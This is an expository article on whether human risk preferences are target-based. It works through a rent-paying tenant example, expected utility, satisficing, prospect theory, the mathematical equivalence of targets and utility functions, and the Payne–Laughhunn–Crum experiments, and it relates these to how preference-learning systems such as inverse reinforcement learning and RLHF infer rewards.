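# Are Human Risk Preferences Target-Based? The Evidence, and What It Means for Systems That Learn Preferences

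## Targets, utility curves and learning preferences from behaviour

Theories of risk preference describe how people choose between options with uncertain results. Most start from how good each possible result would be and how likely it is. A target-based theory adds a target the person is trying to reach, such as a month's rent or a sales quota, and makes the chance of reaching it matter in its own right. Economists and psychologists have argued about such targets for decades. The argument now also matters to engineers who build systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

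A tenant owes 1,000 in rent tonight, cares above all about paying it, and can accept either a sure 60 or a coin flip that pays 120 on heads and nothing on tails. Both offers are worth 60 on average. If the tenant has 950, the sure 60 brings the total to 1,010 and covers the rent, while the coin flip covers it only on heads, so the tenant takes the sure 60. If the tenant has 900, the sure 60 brings the total to only 960, while the coin flip brings it to 1,020 on heads, so the tenant flips the coin.

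The offers and the rent were the same in both cases. A tenant who looks only at the chance of paying will flip the coin with 880 to just under 940 in hand, and will take the sure 60 with 940 to just under 1,000. Below 880 neither offer can cover the rent, and from 1,000 upward the tenant can pay it either way. In those ranges the target can't determine the choice, which must depend on something else about the money.

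### Expected utility and curvature

Early mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payoff, as Bernoulli noted in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of his 1738 paper. The tenant should be indifferent between the two offers under that rule. Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money instead, since an extra coin means less to a rich person than to a poor one. In the modern version, a person has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this as a theory of how people should choose, and notes that classical economists often use it to describe how people do choose. Targets mainly challenge this descriptive use.

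If the utility of having x is √x, a person with 950 gets a utility of √1,010, or about 31.78, from the sure 60. The coin flip gives the average of √1,070 and √950, or about 31.77. The sure 60 is slightly better because the square root flattens as money grows, so going from 950 to 1,010 adds more utility than going from 1,010 to 1,070. Economists interpret this downward bend (concavity) as risk aversion and the opposite bend, as in x², as risk seeking.

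With 900 in hand, the sure 60 gives an expected utility of 30.98 and the coin flip 30.97, so this person takes the sure 60 again. In both cases, they value the coin flip about as much as a certain 59.1. Anyone whose utility for total money is concave throughout will take the sure 60 in both cases, and anyone whose utility is convex throughout will flip the coin in both, so neither kind of curve can produce the tenant's switch.

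A utility curve with a jump at 1,000, the total the tenant needs to pay the rent, can describe the tenant's behaviour. If every total of 1,000 or more has a utility of 1 and every smaller total has a utility of 0, expected utility is exactly the chance of paying the rent. A target can therefore be consistent with expected utility, and Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) proved a general equivalence between the two in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. The tenant's behaviour does conflict with the smooth, steadily bending curve that analysts usually fit.

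### Targets, aspirations, needs and reference points

A target is any level of outcome that a person tries to reach. In the simplest form of the rule, which LiCalzi (1999) sets out in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences Under Uncertainty*, a person ranks each gamble X by P(X ≥ t), the probability that it meets the target t. If the person is unsure of the target, a random quantity T replaces t, and the person ranks gambles by P(X ≥ T). Suppose the landlord may add a late fee of 50, and the tenant puts the chance of that at 60%. The tenant has 950, so taking the sure 60 gives 1,010, which is enough only if there is no fee, a 40% chance. Winning the coin flip gives 1,070, which is enough with or without the fee, so the flip has a 50% chance of meeting the target, and the tenant now prefers it to the sure 60 they took when the rent was certain.

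Targets differ in where they come from. A person who will not sell a house for less than 15,000 has an aspiration level, a self-chosen line between success and failure. The tenant's 1,000 is a need threshold. The lease sets it, and the tenant loses something important by falling short of it. The seller can decide to accept 14,000, but a tenant who decides that 960 is enough still owes 40. Psychologists had the idea of an aspiration level before economists did. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the term to Tamara Dembo's work in German in 1931 and Kurt Lewin's in English in 1935. They add that people may hold several aspiration levels at once. A house buyer might set one each for price, floor size and location, and never work out how much floor space would make up for a worse location.

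A reference point is the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. It can be a target, but it is often what the person already has. The tenant's offers contain only gains if the reference point is the 900 in hand. If it is the 1,000 owed, the sure 60 is a loss of 40, and the coin flip is a gain of 20 or a loss of 100. Reference points are central to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, and to its later version, cumulative prospect theory. In both theories, losses weigh more than equal gains, and people distort probabilities. LiCalzi notes that Kahneman and Tversky allowed the reference point to differ from the status quo and to move over time.

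The extra weight on losses puts a kink in the utility curve, a sudden change of slope, which affects choices differently from a jump. Suppose the reference point is 1,000, gains count at face value and losses count double. For a tenant with 950, the sure 60 scores 10 and the coin flip scores −15. For a tenant with 900, the scores are −80 and −90, so with the kink alone both tenants take the sure 60. Prospect theory also makes the curve convex over losses, so the second 50 of a loss counts for less than the first. If the curve bends enough, the tenant with 900 prefers the coin flip. A jump and a kinked, bent curve can therefore predict the same pair of choices. They differ in how they value ending up with 999, which is a failure under a jump at 1,000 but almost as good as 1,000 under a kink.

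### Early theories of safety, satisficing and shortfall

The economist A. D. Roy put a need threshold at the centre of investment theory in 1952. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe his safety-first rule, which is to choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, where disaster is a level of final wealth that the investor fixes in advance. As they state it, the rule also requires expected final wealth to be no lower than the disaster level. The tenant with 950 meets this condition, since both offers lead to 1,010 on average. The tenant with 900 does not, since both lead to 960. In this form, Roy's rule therefore doesn't cover a person who has to gamble to have any chance of avoiding disaster.

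Three years later the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), asked how people can choose when they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. His answer, now known as satisficing, is to take an option that is good enough. Simon replaced the full utility function with one that has two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and his example was the seller with the 15,000 house. Any sensible seller would prefer 25,000 to 16,000, even though this function rates both as satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both to choose from, and that a two-valued function can be a fair approximation when extra money adds little. In his model the seller takes the first satisfactory offer, and the threshold for what is satisfactory rises when such offers are easy to find and falls when they are hard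 to find.

Satisficing differs from what the tenant does. The tenant compares two probabilities and takes the larger, which is a form of maximising. Under Simon's rule, a person accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. The sure 60 qualifies when the tenant has 950, but neither offer qualifies when the tenant has 900. Simon's chooser would then look for another option, perhaps a loan, or lower the aspiration level, which would not help a tenant.

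A cut-off also doesn't prove that someone is satisficing, because a maximiser can use one too. In an appendix, Simon showed that a seller who maximises the expected sale price has an acceptance price, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. If the house must be sold by tomorrow, and tomorrow's best offer is equally likely to be 12,000 or 16,000, waiting is worth 14,000, so the maximiser accepts anything above that today. Such a seller needs to know the distribution of future offers, and Simon thought people rarely do. Whether satisficing is a mistake also depends on what people know about the possible outcomes. Artinger and colleagues conclude that it usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do very well when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

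In 1977 the mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed a measure of risk that counts only results below a target. It raises each shortfall to a power α and takes the probability-weighted average:

$$\text{risk}(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[(t - X)^{\alpha}\ \text{if } X < t,\ \text{otherwise } 0\big]$$

*The Risk Preferences of Individual Investors* notes that the probability of loss, the expected loss and the semi-variance (the average squared shortfall) are all special cases of this risk measure. In Fishburn's model, people weigh this risk against the average return. The tenant's two offers have the same average, so the choice between them depends only on their risk.

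| α | What it measures | 950 in hand: sure 60 | 950 in hand: coin flip | 900 in hand: sure 60 | 900 in hand: coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | chance of falling short | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | average shortfall | 0 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | average squared shortfall | 0 | 1,250 | 1,600 | 5,000 |

With 900 in hand, a tenant flips the coin only if α is below about 0.76. A tenant with a higher α has the same target but takes the sure 60, because being 100 short is so much worse than being 40 short. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing both the target and how much the size of a miss matters to the tenant.

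### How a system learns preferences from choices

Preference learning works in the opposite direction, inferring what people want from what they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that do this. Economists estimate models of people's decisions over time. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, to infer a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, from a sequence of actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

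A toy version of the route problem shows the steps. A commuter can take a toll road, which takes 20 minutes and costs 3, or a free road, which takes 30 minutes. The designer of the learning system starts with some candidate wants. Say a minute is worth either 0.50 or 0.10 to the commuter. At 0.50 a minute the toll road costs 13 in all and the free road 15, and at 0.10 a minute they cost 5 and 3. Next the designer needs a rule that links wants to actions. If the rule were that people always take the better road, one absent-minded trip would eliminate the true candidate for good. Designers therefore build in some noise, and the rule most of them use is the Boltzmann rule, here in the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified:

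$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option the person had. An option's probability relative to the others rises exponentially with its reward. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. With β at 1, the commuter takes the toll road with probability 0.88 if a minute is worth 0.50, and with probability 0.12 if it is worth 0.10. Finally, the system applies Bayes' rule. If it starts with even odds on the two candidates, one trip on the toll road raises the probability of the 0.50 candidate to 88%, and a second trip raises it to 98%.

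When an option is a gamble, Jeon and colleagues replace r(c) with the gamble's expected reward. This models the person as an expected-utility maximiser who makes random errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the Boltzmann rule the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. The rule also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. With two options, the rule reduces to a logistic function of the difference in reward, which is the form Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

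One justification for the Boltzmann formula comes from economics. Rawat and Rust derive it for people who always choose what is best for them, but whose reward has a part that the observer cannot see. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, their choices appear to the observer to follow the Boltzmann formula. Another justification is an axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this axiom among the reasons for using the formula.

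Jeon and colleagues add a third derivation of the Boltzmann rule, which bears directly on targets. They assume only that a satisficing person's reward falls short of the maximum by some fixed amount on average, and they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That seems too strong, because their threshold applies to the average reward over many choices, whereas Simon's applies to each option as it comes up. If Simon's seller is offered 16,000 and later 25,000, the house has already been sold when the second offer arrives. A Boltzmann seller whose reward is money treats the two offers as alternatives and is more likely to choose 25,000, increasingly so as the gap between them widens. The rule also doesn't cover an aspiration level that changes with experience, since, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, Boltzmann rationality is not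 itself a model of learning.

### Do people use targets, and does a learner need to know?

Whether people choose by targets depends on their psychology and circumstances, and it doesn't settle whether a system that ignored targets would learn the wrong preferences. If the tenant's rent, savings and offers never changed, a system could fit an ordinary curve to the choices and predict them well without representing the rent. A tenant might also have no goal in mind and simply dislike eviction, and a system with no record of the rent could still get that tenant's preferences badly wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes how this happens with travel data. When the model leaves out part of a person's situation, the learned reward can absorb constraints and beliefs that are not preferences.

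The choice rule can fail as well. Horter and colleagues observe that a fixed β treats every departure from the best option as uniform random noise. But a tenant who gambles with 900 and plays safe with 950 is not choosing at random. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further and concludes that if the rule cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

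How much this matters depends on what the learned preferences will be used for. Rawat and Rust stress that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that economists want the right one so they can predict what people will do under new conditions, such as a cut in Denmark's car tax. If the rent rises to 1,050, the tenant with 950 in hand can no longer cover it with the sure 60 and should switch to the coin flip. A system that had attributed the tenant's earlier caution to a concave utility curve would still predict the sure 60.

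## Theory: when a target and a utility curve are the same thing

For a tenant who cares only about paying the rent, the target is a jump in utility at 1,000. If the target can be uncertain, nearly every utility curve can be written as a target, including smooth concave ones. LiCalzi credits this result, for gambles with known probabilities, to Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996). Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to gambles whose probabilities are the person's own estimates.

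### From a utility curve to a target

Take a utility function U that never falls as money increases and that stays between a lowest and a highest value. Adding a constant to U, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes none of the choices it implies. We can therefore subtract the lowest value and divide by the range, so that U runs from 0 to 1. A cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x, also rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. So there is a random amount T for which P(T ≤ x) = U(x). (If U has a jump, its value at the jump must be the upper one.)

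Now suppose that T is independent of the gamble X, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the other. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)] = \sum_x P(X = x)\,P(T \le x) = \sum_x P(X = x,\ T \le x) = P(X \ge T)$$

The first step replaces U(x) with the probability that x meets the target. The second step needs independence, because we can multiply the two probabilities to get the chance of both events only if the events are independent. Conversely, anyone who maximises the chance of meeting an independent target T is maximising expected utility, with the distribution function of T as the utility function.

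For amounts between 0 and 100, the square-root utility becomes √x/10 after scaling. It matches a target that has a 50% chance of being 25 or less, since √25/10 is 0.5. Without an upper limit on the amounts, √x grows forever, and no scaling can fit it between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore requires a bounded utility function, though an analyst can usually cap the amounts at a very large sum.

The slope of the utility curve at x is the target's probability density at x. On this reading, an extra coin is worth more to a poor person because it is more likely to be the one that brings their wealth up to the target.

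### One choice under four targets

Suppose a person can take a sure 50 or flip a coin for 100 or nothing. The table gives the chance of meeting each of four targets.

| Target | Sure 50 | Coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 40 | 1 | 0.50 | sure 50 |
| exactly 60 | 0 | 0.50 | coin flip |
| exponential, mean 50 | 0.63 | 0.43 | sure 50 |
| normal, mean 60, standard deviation 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | coin flip |

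The exponential target is most likely to be close to zero, but it has a long tail of high values. Its distribution function is 1 − e^(−x/50), so the sure 50 meets it with probability 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. Winning the coin flip meets it with probability 0.86 and losing never does, so the flip overall meets it with probability 0.43. The normal target is usually near 60. The sure 50 is two-thirds of a standard deviation below 60 and meets the target a quarter of the time, while 100 is almost certain to meet it.

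Economists already use 1 − e^(−x/50) as a utility function. It describes a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose choices don't change if every payoff rises by the same amount. Someone who needs an unknown, exponentially distributed sum will make the same choice as this person between any two gambles that are independent of that sum, so we can't distinguish the two people by observing more choices of this kind.

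The shape of the target's distribution determines a person's attitude to risk. If lower targets are always more likely than higher ones, the utility curve is concave and the person avoids risk. If the density has a single peak, the curve is convex below the peak and concave above it, which is the S-shape in prospect theory. LiCalzi adds that losses weigh more than gains if targets just below the peak are more likely than targets just above it. *The Pearson System of Utility Functions* (LiCalzi and Sorato, 2003) turns a family of probability distributions from the 1890s, which includes the exponential and the normal, into utility functions.

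### What the equivalence means

Bordley and LiCalzi start from Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. They conclude that nobody can tell whether a person who satisfies the axioms is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

Bordley and LiCalzi also argue that utilities were already probabilities. To measure the utility of 50, an analyst can ask a person what chance of getting 100, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a sure 50. A person with the exponential target should answer about 73%, because 100 meets the target with probability 0.86, and 73% of that is 0.63, the probability that 50 meets it. They propose that people who find such questions hard could draw the probability density of their target instead.

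Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, do not accept this reading. They use the same mathematics but treat the scaled utility as a measure of preference, separate from beliefs about events. The disagreement matters when T corresponds to nothing in the person's life. The tenant's late fee is a real event that the tenant can have beliefs about. A person who dislikes risk may have no amount in mind, and T is then only a convenient way of writing the curve. The proof applies to both people, so it can't be evidence that either of them thinks about targets.

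### Adding a target to an ordinary utility function

Few people care only about success. The tenant would presumably like to have money left after paying the rent. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, allow for this by adding the overall probabilities of success and failure to expected utility. If reaching t counts as success, we can write the value of a gamble as:

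$$V(X) = \mathbb{E}[u(X)] + \mu\,P(X \ge t) - \lambda\,P(X < t)$$

Here u is an ordinary utility function, μ is the weight on success and λ is the weight on failure. A probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The two extra terms are therefore averages over outcomes, just as expected utility is, and we can fold them into a single utility function:

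$$v(x) = u(x) + \mu \ \text{ if } x \ge t, \qquad v(x) = u(x) - \lambda \ \text{ if } x < t$$

V(X) is the expected value of v(X), and v has a jump of size μ + λ at t. Since every outcome is either a success or a failure, choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. A bonus of 40 for success produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 40 for failure. The weights can have separate effects only if landing exactly on t counts as neither.

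Suppose u(x) is 10√x and the target is 60. Without the target, the sure 50 is worth 70.7 and the coin flip for 100 is worth 50. Only the coin flip can reach the target, and it does so half the time, so it gains half the jump. The person flips the coin only if the jump exceeds 41.4. Someone with a smaller jump cares about the target but still takes the sure 50.

The theorem covers this model too. Let u(x) be x for amounts from 0 to 100, and let the jump at 60 be worth 100. After scaling, v is the distribution function of a target that has a 50% chance of being exactly 60 and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A person who cares about both money and success therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares only about meeting this uncertain target.

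Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, contrast prospect theory with a version that penalises only failure, by a fixed amount however large the shortfall. Their u is concave throughout. Suppose the tenant has 800 and can again take a sure 60 or flip a coin for 120. Neither offer can cover the rent, so the penalty applies either way, and the concave u favours the sure 60. Under prospect theory with a reference point of 1,000, both offers leave the tenant with a loss, and the convex curve over losses favours the coin flip.

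### Telling a jump from a kink

A jump and a kink also lead to different choices just below the threshold. Working within expected utility, Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, define two attitudes towards gambles that lead to either failure or success. Under failure avoidance, a person who is likely to fail will take a risk to reach any success, however slight. Under success attachment, such a person will take a risk to escape any failure, however narrow. Alaoui and Penta prove that a person can have both attitudes only if utility jumps at the threshold. The kinked S-curve of prospect theory fits only failure avoidance.

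Suppose the tenant has 999.50 and can spend 0.50 on a lottery ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of paying 100. The ticket is fairly priced, and losing leaves the tenant with 999. If only the jump at 1,000 matters, the tenant buys the ticket, because keeping the money means certain failure. If the curve instead has a kink at 1,000 that doubles losses, keeping the money scores −1 and buying the ticket scores about −1.5, so the tenant declines. Adding prospect theory's usual curvature doesn't change this. However, a person who overweights small probabilities might buy the ticket even without a jump, so a test of this kind has to account for that overweighting.

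Alaoui and Penta note that an observer can locate the threshold from choices alone. A learning system that allowed for jumps in utility could therefore, in principle, discover that something important happens at 1,000 without being told about the rent. In *No aspiration to win?*, however, Diecidue, Levy and Ven (2015) tested for a jump in people's utility at zero and found no support for one.

### When the target depends on the outcome

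The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the gamble. Suppose a household needs 40 in a mild month and 140 in a cold one, and both kinds of month are equally likely. A gamble that pays 100 in mild months and nothing in cold ones covers the need half the time. A gamble that pays 100 in cold months and nothing in mild ones never covers it. A coin flip for 100, independent of the weather, covers it a quarter of the time. All three gambles pay 100 with a probability of 50%, so any utility function of money alone must rate them equally.

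The general formula replaces U(x) with P(T ≤ x | X = x), the chance that x meets the target given that the gamble has paid x. This chance can vary from one gamble to the next even when x is the same. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) shows that a gamble can therefore be better by the usual standard but less likely to meet the target. In one example, five random numbers are drawn from the same continuous distribution, and the target is the smaller of the first two. One gamble pays the larger of the first two, and another pays the largest of the remaining three. The second gamble is better by the usual standard because it has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount. But the first always meets the target, while the second misses it 10% of the time.

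They also give a formula for a gamble and a target that are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If both have standard deviation σ, it becomes:

$$P(X \ge T) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_X - \mu_T}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and μ_X and μ_T are the means. With a mean target of 60 and a σ of 15, an uncorrelated gamble with a mean of 70 succeeds 68% of the time. A gamble with a mean of 65 succeeds 70% of the time if its correlation with the target is 0.8. A person who wants the best chance of meeting the target will therefore accept a mean that is 5 lower in exchange for a gamble that tends to pay more when the target is higher.

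Expected utility can accommodate this behaviour, but not with a utility function of money alone. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an investor who values the same return less when inflation is high. An economist could write a separate utility curve for each state of the world, but Bordley and LiCalzi think the investor would find it easier to state a separate target for each. If inflation is the only link between the returns and the target, measuring both in real terms can remove the correlation and restore the equivalence. An apparent target effect may therefore only be the result of measuring the outcome in the wrong units.

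### When the target depends on the options

A person's target may also depend on the available options. LiCalzi uses this idea to explain a version of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a sure 2,400 or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure 2,400. In a second problem, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second problem removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first, and under expected utility, removing the same chance from both can't reverse a preference.

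LiCalzi starts with a target that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,500. In the first problem, the gamble has a 0.9636 chance of meeting that target, and the sure option has a 0.96 chance. If the target is exactly 2,400, the gamble's chance is 0.99 and the sure option's is 1. So people will take the sure option if its presence leads them to put a weight of at least 0.27 on a target of 2,400. The second problem has no sure option, so the original target applies, and the 33% chance of 2,500 is the better choice.

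These people maximise expected utility within each problem, but their utility function changes between the problems, so no single curve fits both. LiCalzi chose the weight to fit answers that were already known, and prospect theory can explain the same answers by overweighting the 1% chance of nothing.

Some changes in the target do not have this effect. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a person whose target moves part of the way towards whatever the gamble pays. Suppose the target starts at 60 and moves a quarter of the way. If the gamble pays 100, the target rises to 70, and the payoff still meets it. If the gamble pays 20, the target falls to 50, and the payoff still misses it. Each payoff meets or misses the target just as it did before the target moved, so the original utility curve still describes the person's choices.

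Keeping the utility curve fixed can even make the target change with the options. *Normative target-based decision making* (Abbas and Matheson, 2005) introduces the aspiration equivalent, the single known target that gives a gamble a chance of success equal to its expected utility. In one of the paper's examples, a risk-averse person faces a gamble that pays between 0 and 200, most often about 100. Its expected utility is about 0.90, so the aspiration equivalent is about 44, the amount that the gamble exceeds 90% of the time.

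Each gamble has its own aspiration equivalent. In another of their examples, a project manager has a revenue target of $3 million and an 85% chance of meeting it. When a better plan turns up, applying the executive's same attitude to risk gives a target of $4.1 million and a 95% chance of meeting it. If the manager picks the plan with the best chance of meeting its own target, that choice also maximises the executive's expected utility. An observer who saw only the targets would see them change with the options, even though the executive's utility curve stayed the same.

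### When the target moves over time

When a known target rises, a person's choice can reverse, as the tenant's did when the rent went up. No fixed utility curve can describe the choices both before and after such a reversal.

People may also expect their target to move without knowing in which direction. Bordley and LiCalzi model this by letting the centre of a normal target drift at random, which makes targets further in the future more uncertain. If the centre of the target with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 shifts each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, the target's standard deviation a year ahead is about 38. The coin flip then has a 0.46 chance of meeting the target and the sure 50 has a 0.40 chance, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 today. The utility curve is flatter, so the person is less eager to gamble below 60 and less cautious above it.

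As time passes, the person learns how the target has moved and revises the curve again. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that this is likely to make choices inconsistent over time. A plan that looked best a year in advance may no longer look best when the day comes, even if the payoffs haven't changed.

### When there are several targets

If money is the only attribute, any bounded utility function that never falls can serve as the distribution of a target. But Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, conclude that some utility functions over two or more attributes, such as the size and location of a house, are not distribution functions, and that some do not fit a more flexible target model either.

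The first problem comes from a rule about probabilities. Suppose each attribute can be low or high, and U(x, y) is the chance that a house with attributes x and y meets both targets. Then

$$U(\text{high}, \text{high}) - U(\text{high}, \text{low}) - U(\text{low}, \text{high}) + U(\text{low}, \text{low})$$

is the probability that both targets lie between low and high, so it can't be negative. Now consider a buyer who wants either a garden or a park nearby and gains nothing from having both. The buyer's utility is 0 with neither and 1 in the other three cases, so the expression equals −1. More of either attribute is never worse for this buyer, but the utility function still isn't a distribution function.

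A more flexible target model can handle the garden and the park by giving a utility to each combination of targets met, so that meeting one can be as good as meeting both. But if each attribute has only one target, the expression above has the same sign, or is zero, wherever we draw the line between low and high. The model therefore can't describe a buyer for whom size and location reinforce each other in cheap houses and substitute for each other in expensive ones. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest trees of lower-level and higher-level targets for such cases. For example, a house might be worth buying if the price is reasonable, or if the location and the facilities are both good enough.

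### Observations that could separate a target from a curve

To distinguish a target from a fixed, smooth utility function of money, an observer has to change something that affects the two differently. The table lists four such changes. The options are still the sure 50 and the coin flip for 100, and the target is a known 60 unless the table gives another value.

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Adding money to every payoff can reverse the choices of a person with a target, but it can do the same for a person with a smooth S-shaped utility curve centred on 60, and the normal target is equivalent to such a curve. Uncertainty about the target can also hide the effect of crossing it. With a known target of 60, raising a payoff from 59 to 61 raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. With the normal target, the same change raises the chance by only 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a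 change from 49 to 51.

Moving the target is a stronger test, provided the move doesn't also change how much money the person keeps. Changing the threshold for winning a non-monetary prize would meet this condition, but a rent increase doesn't, because every tenant who pays it has less left to spend.

| Change | Fixed smooth curve | Target | What else could explain the target pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
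| Add 20 to every payoff | A concave curve still favours the sure payment | The person switches from the coin flip to the sure payment, now 70 | A smooth S-shaped curve with its steepest part near 60 |
| Move the target from 40 to 60 and leave the payoffs alone | No change | The person switches from the sure 50 to the coin flip | A reference point that moves with the target |
| Raise one payoff from 59 to 61 | A small gain, much like going from 49 to 51 | A large gain, while going from 49 to 51 adds little or nothing | A smooth curve that is very steep near 60 |
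| Let the target vary, and have the 100 arrive when it is high instead of when it is low | No change, since the odds of each payoff are the same | The gamble becomes less attractive if 100 can meet only the low target, and more attractive if the 100 is needed only when the target is high | A utility function that depends on circumstances as well as money |

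## Experiments that move the payoffs or the target

If people choose by targets, an experimenter should be able to reverse their choices by moving every payoff across the target or moving the target past the payoffs. Researchers have done both since about 1980, and choices usually reverse. The reasons are harder to establish, because a reference point can produce many of the same reversals, and in some experiments participants were paid only if they reached the target.

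### Adding the same amount to every payoff

Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, asked 30 students at Duke University to choose between the two gambles in each of a series of pairs. In the eight key pairs, both gambles had the same average payoff, but one had widely spread payoffs and the other had payoffs close together. They assumed that the students' target was zero, and shifted every payoff in a pair up or down by $26 or $30 so that one gamble's payoffs were all above or all below zero. The table shows one of these pairs.

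| Added to every payoff | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble | Share choosing the wide gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 74 (50%), 30 (10%), −25 (40%) | 40 (30%), 30 (50%), 15 (20%) | 17% |
| 0 | 44 (50%), 0 (10%), −55 (40%) | 10 (30%), 0 (50%), −15 (20%) | 37% |
| −30 | 14 (50%), −30 (10%), −85 (40%) | −20 (30%), −30 (50%), −45 (20%) | 67% |

Only the wide gamble can lose money after 30 is added, and only the wide gamble can win money after 30 is subtracted. Over all eight key pairs, students chose the wide gamble 23% of the time after an addition and 67% of the time after a subtraction. In 120 of 240 comparisons, the same student chose the narrow gamble after the addition and the wide one after the subtraction, as predicted. In 16, the student did the opposite. Payne and colleagues saw little sign of reversals when they paired two wide gambles or two narrow ones, where the shift affected both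 gambles alike.

Ten of the students thought aloud as they chose. Most of them soon remarked on whether a gamble offered any chance of winning or of losing, but they also weighed the amounts. One student turned down the wide gamble after the subtraction because a possible gain of 14 did not offset a possible loss of 85.

In this experiment, the gamble that was more likely to win before any shift was also the more variable one. A second experiment, with 42 students, included a pair in which the gamble more likely to win was the less variable one. Again, depending on the pair, 86% or 90% of the students chose the gamble when it could only win, and 14% or 12% chose it after a subtraction meant it could only lose. Of the 42 students, 30 or 33 switched, all in the predicted direction.

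The third experiment used 84 managers at European firms and multiplied the amounts by $100,000. The managers were told that their decisions would be judged against a return of zero. The managers chose the wide gamble 35% of the time after an addition and 66% after a subtraction.

Nobody with a concave utility function should make these switches, because every such function ranks the narrow gamble higher in each key pair. This is called second-order stochastic dominance, and adding or subtracting the same amount from both gambles doesn't change it. Yet participants in the three experiments chose the narrow gamble after both the addition and the subtraction in only 159 of 660 comparisons (24%).

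Fishburn's model of shortfalls below a target can explain the switches for some people. With 30 added, the narrow gamble has the same average as the wide gamble but no risk, because it never falls below zero. With 30 subtracted, the prediction depends on α, the power applied to each shortfall. For the pair in the table, the wide gamble has the lower risk only if α is below about 0.77. Someone with a higher α gives more weight to large losses and should keep choosing the narrow gamble.

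Cumulative prospect theory can explain the switches without a target. With zero as the reference point and the parameter values Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the narrow gamble scores higher when 30 is added (18.2 against 4.7), and the wide one scores higher when 30 is subtracted (−42.5 against −44.3). The theory therefore predicts the reversal without a jump in utility at zero. Payne and colleagues used "target return", "reference point" and "aspiration level" interchangeably, and their experiments could not have distinguished between them. Diecidue, Levy and Ven did not find a jump in utility at zero, which favours the reference-point explanation.

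### Setting the target by instruction

Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1981) ran a more direct test in *Further Tests of Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, giving managers different targets for the same gambles. The managers' choices supported a model the researchers had proposed the year before, in which the choice depends on where the target falls among the possible payoffs.

For the unshifted gambles in the table, the narrow gamble can't miss a target of −30, so nearly everyone should choose it. Only the wide gamble can reach a target of 30, so most people should choose that one. Both gambles are certain to meet a target below −55 and certain to miss one above 44. In those ranges, the model predicts that the preference for one gamble over the other weakens as the target moves further away.

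No fixed utility function for money can explain this result, but prospect theory can if the managers used the assigned target as their reference point. The managers may also have followed the instruction because meeting a company's target is part of their job.

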